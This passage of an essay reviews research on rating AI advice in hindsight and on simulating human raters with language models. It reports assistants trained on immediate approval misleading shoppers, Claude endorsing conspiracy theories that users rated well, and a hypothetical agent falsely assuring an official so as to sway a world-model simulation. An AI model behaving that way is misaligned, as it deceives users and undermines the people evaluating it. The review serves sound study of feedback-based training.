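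The researchers then gave the shop-trained models standard tests on subjects this training had not covered. On questions from HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise invented information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight. On TrustLLM, a set of similar tests, its average accuracy was 44%, 43% and 50%. The benefit of hindsight training on HaluEval was mostly that it avoided the drop caused by immediate ratings, but on TrustLLM it raised accuracy above the starting level.

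Finally, 200 people used the shop, half with each kind of assistant. The researchers gave each person a requirement and asked for a rating after the decision. They then told buyers whether their item met the requirement, asked everyone for a second rating, and let buyers return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
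| Second satisfaction rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for both assistants, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The evidence is strong for this shop, but it comes from ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose from a few preset questions instead of chatting freely.

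### Advice that people come to regret

Real users' ratings show a similar gap between immediate approval and later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. It looked for conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as ones in which Claude wrote all of a user's romantic messages. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. But the rate was well below average when users had already acted on such help, for instance by sending a message Claude had written. These users often said they regretted it.

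The researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify this last group, which partly explains its low ratings. More worryingly, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, gave more positive ratings than average, and most still held the beliefs. People can correct a rating in hindsight only if they find out what went wrong. Somebody told the buyers in the shop, but a user who believes a conspiracy theory may never find out.

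Immediate approval doesn't always make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model Anthropic had trained to predict which responses are helpful, honest and harmless. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to bring out this kind of advice, the share of distorting responses hardly changed. This result is less alarming than those from the shop, but a model meant to reward honest help should have reduced that share.

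Waiting for the real consequences of advice, instead of simulating them, is slow, and the results are hard to interpret. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. Those who had discussed a personal problem had no better well-being than the control group. Developers can't tell from group averages like these which pieces of advice were good.

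### Outcomes that raters don't know how to value

To rate advice immediately, a rater has to forecast what will happen and judge how good that would be. RLHS supplies the forecast, so the rater only has to judge. This was easy in the shop because the researchers had told every customer what they needed.

In the tax office, a contractor might choose to keep paying refunds (response B) for fear that families would be short of rent. A simulation in which most families manage for a week might change the contractor's mind, and should if it is accurate. The simulation would not help a contractor who doesn't know whether one copy of an agent can independently check the others. Even after seeing a simulation of life in such a future, people may mispredict how they would feel living in it, as healthy people do when they imagine being ill.

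The forecast is also much less reliable than in the shop, because a language model would have to invent what happens next. Its prompt would have to describe what the agent did, so the developer couldn't keep out all of the agent's output. If the agent tells the official that the problem is under control, the model may continue the story as if it were. The agent could then influence the simulation as well as the rater, which RLHS is meant to prevent.

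Researchers can check a label by giving the same case to several world models. If raters prefer response A after reading one model's simulation and response B after reading another's, the label depends on the choice of world model and shouldn't be treated as a human value in training.

Showing each rater a single outcome also hides rare disasters. Suppose response B works out slightly better than response A in 95% of simulations, but in the other 5% the faulty copies delete the tax records. Raters who each see one simulation will choose B about 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B's score is then about 3 higher than A's, however bad the disaster is. Raters could take the disaster into account if they saw several simulations of each response, including the worst, along with how often each outcome occurred.

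### Language models in place of raters

Collecting 11,000 comparisons from people for every task would be expensive, which is one reason to use a language model as the rater. Liang and colleagues checked their model against 30 people's judgments of each of ten shopping scenarios, and it agreed with the majority in all ten. This is a small test, since a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time. The people and the model had also received the same requirements, so the check didn't test whether the model could predict what people want.

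A more ambitious approach is to simulate particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions in the role of that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

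The repeat answers matter because a simulation can't be expected to match a person better than the person matches themselves. The project became known for the figure of 85%. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an experiment in which simulated adults judge Canada's AI strategy, this means the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans.

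Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, and the raw figures are more informative than the ratio:

| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
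| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, is already 75% as accurate as people's own repeat answers. Simulations based on interviews closed half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers brought this to two thirds. This is impressive, but a ratio of 85% makes the simulations sound closer to the real people than they were.

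The simulations were less accurate on behaviour. In five games played for real money, the interviews and survey answers didn't improve predictions of how much people would share or contribute. Predicting the average choice for everyone was about as accurate. In five psychology experiments, the order of the simulated effects by size was accurate, but the typical effect was 4.9 times too large. A developer who ran a scope test on simulated raters could therefore conclude that people respond strongly to the number of delayed refunds even though they barely notice it.

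Later results are mixed. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared simulated individuals with the real ones on many tasks and found an average correlation of only 0.20. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which reviews that study, reports that the simulations' accuracy across 164 outcomes was 0.748 with a detailed profile of the person, 0.746 with basic demographic facts and 0.734 with no information. Lee (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, got better results for patterns across people. Lee gave models people's answers to one questionnaire, had the models complete another, and compared the links between the two questionnaires with those in real data. The simulated and real links correlated at 0.70 to 0.73, mostly because the models got the direction of the links right, rather than their strength.

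### From familiar questions to unprecedented ones

Suppose simulated raters match real ones on a thousand questions about work, religion and politics. They may have learned how people reason, or only how people tend to answer questions of this kind. Either would explain the matches, but the two could lead to different answers about the tax office, so asking more questions about religion won't show which explanation is right.

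Park and colleagues estimate that the interview transcripts contain explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. A two-hour interview about someone's childhood, job and politics will contain far less about copies of an AI agent checking one another, so the language model has to guess what such a person would think.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that these guesses will often be wrong, because models generalise to text that resembles their training data rather than to situations with a similar meaning. It accepts that larger models make fewer of these errors, and models have improved considerably since it was published. But few researchers have tested this directly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared language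 models' predictions about new scenarios with people's.

Many questions described as new closely resemble old ones. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a model on questions it hadn't seen, but they came from families of surveys it had seen. On average, 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% when the researchers used the national figure. That is a useful improvement, but it doesn't show that the model would do well on a subject no survey has covered.

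Simulated experts have also failed to track change over time. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared language models with real respondents to a cybersecurity survey over several years. Agreement was low in every year, and the models' answers hardly varied with the date. Their answers matched their own earlier answers much more than they matched the experts'. A language model can therefore give stable answers to a question that most people could only guess at.

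If developers only want to know what people would say about strict cases, they could record the model's predictions for 50 new ones, including the tax office, and then put the same cases to several hundred people. If the two sets of answers agree well, developers would have reason to use the model for similar cases. But even a perfect simulation would copy people's mistakes. If real contractors picture the agents as tireless clerks, an accurate simulation will reproduce that picture, and neither set of answers will be based on knowing what living with such an office would be like.

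Some researchers use simulated people to explore a range of reactions instead of predicting the typical one. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) had an AI system improve programs that invent 25 characters for any setting, keeping the programs whose characters gave the widest range of answers to a questionnaire. The ten settings held back for the final test included a world in 2035 where AI has taken over nearly all office work, a revolution over AI-driven inequality in 2040, and Viking warriors in Valhalla.

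The characters' answers covered 82% of the possible range on average across these ten settings. Nobody knows how realistic the answers about 2035 are, because there are no real answers to compare them with. The researchers did compare the characters with real people on an ordinary personality questionnaire, where the characters covered 62.9% of the range of real answers and a second group of real people covered 91.1%. The programs are also designed to spread the characters out, so if ten of the 25 are furious about losing their jobs, this doesn't mean that 40% of people would be.

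Such characters are more useful for finding problems that a developer has overlooked. When the researchers showed them a plan for moving to London, some pointed out that the landlord would want a deposit before the first salary arrived. For the tax office, a character might be a widow whose husband's refund goes to an account the bank has closed. The developer can check whether this could happen and, if so, add it to the case and ask real people to judge the result.
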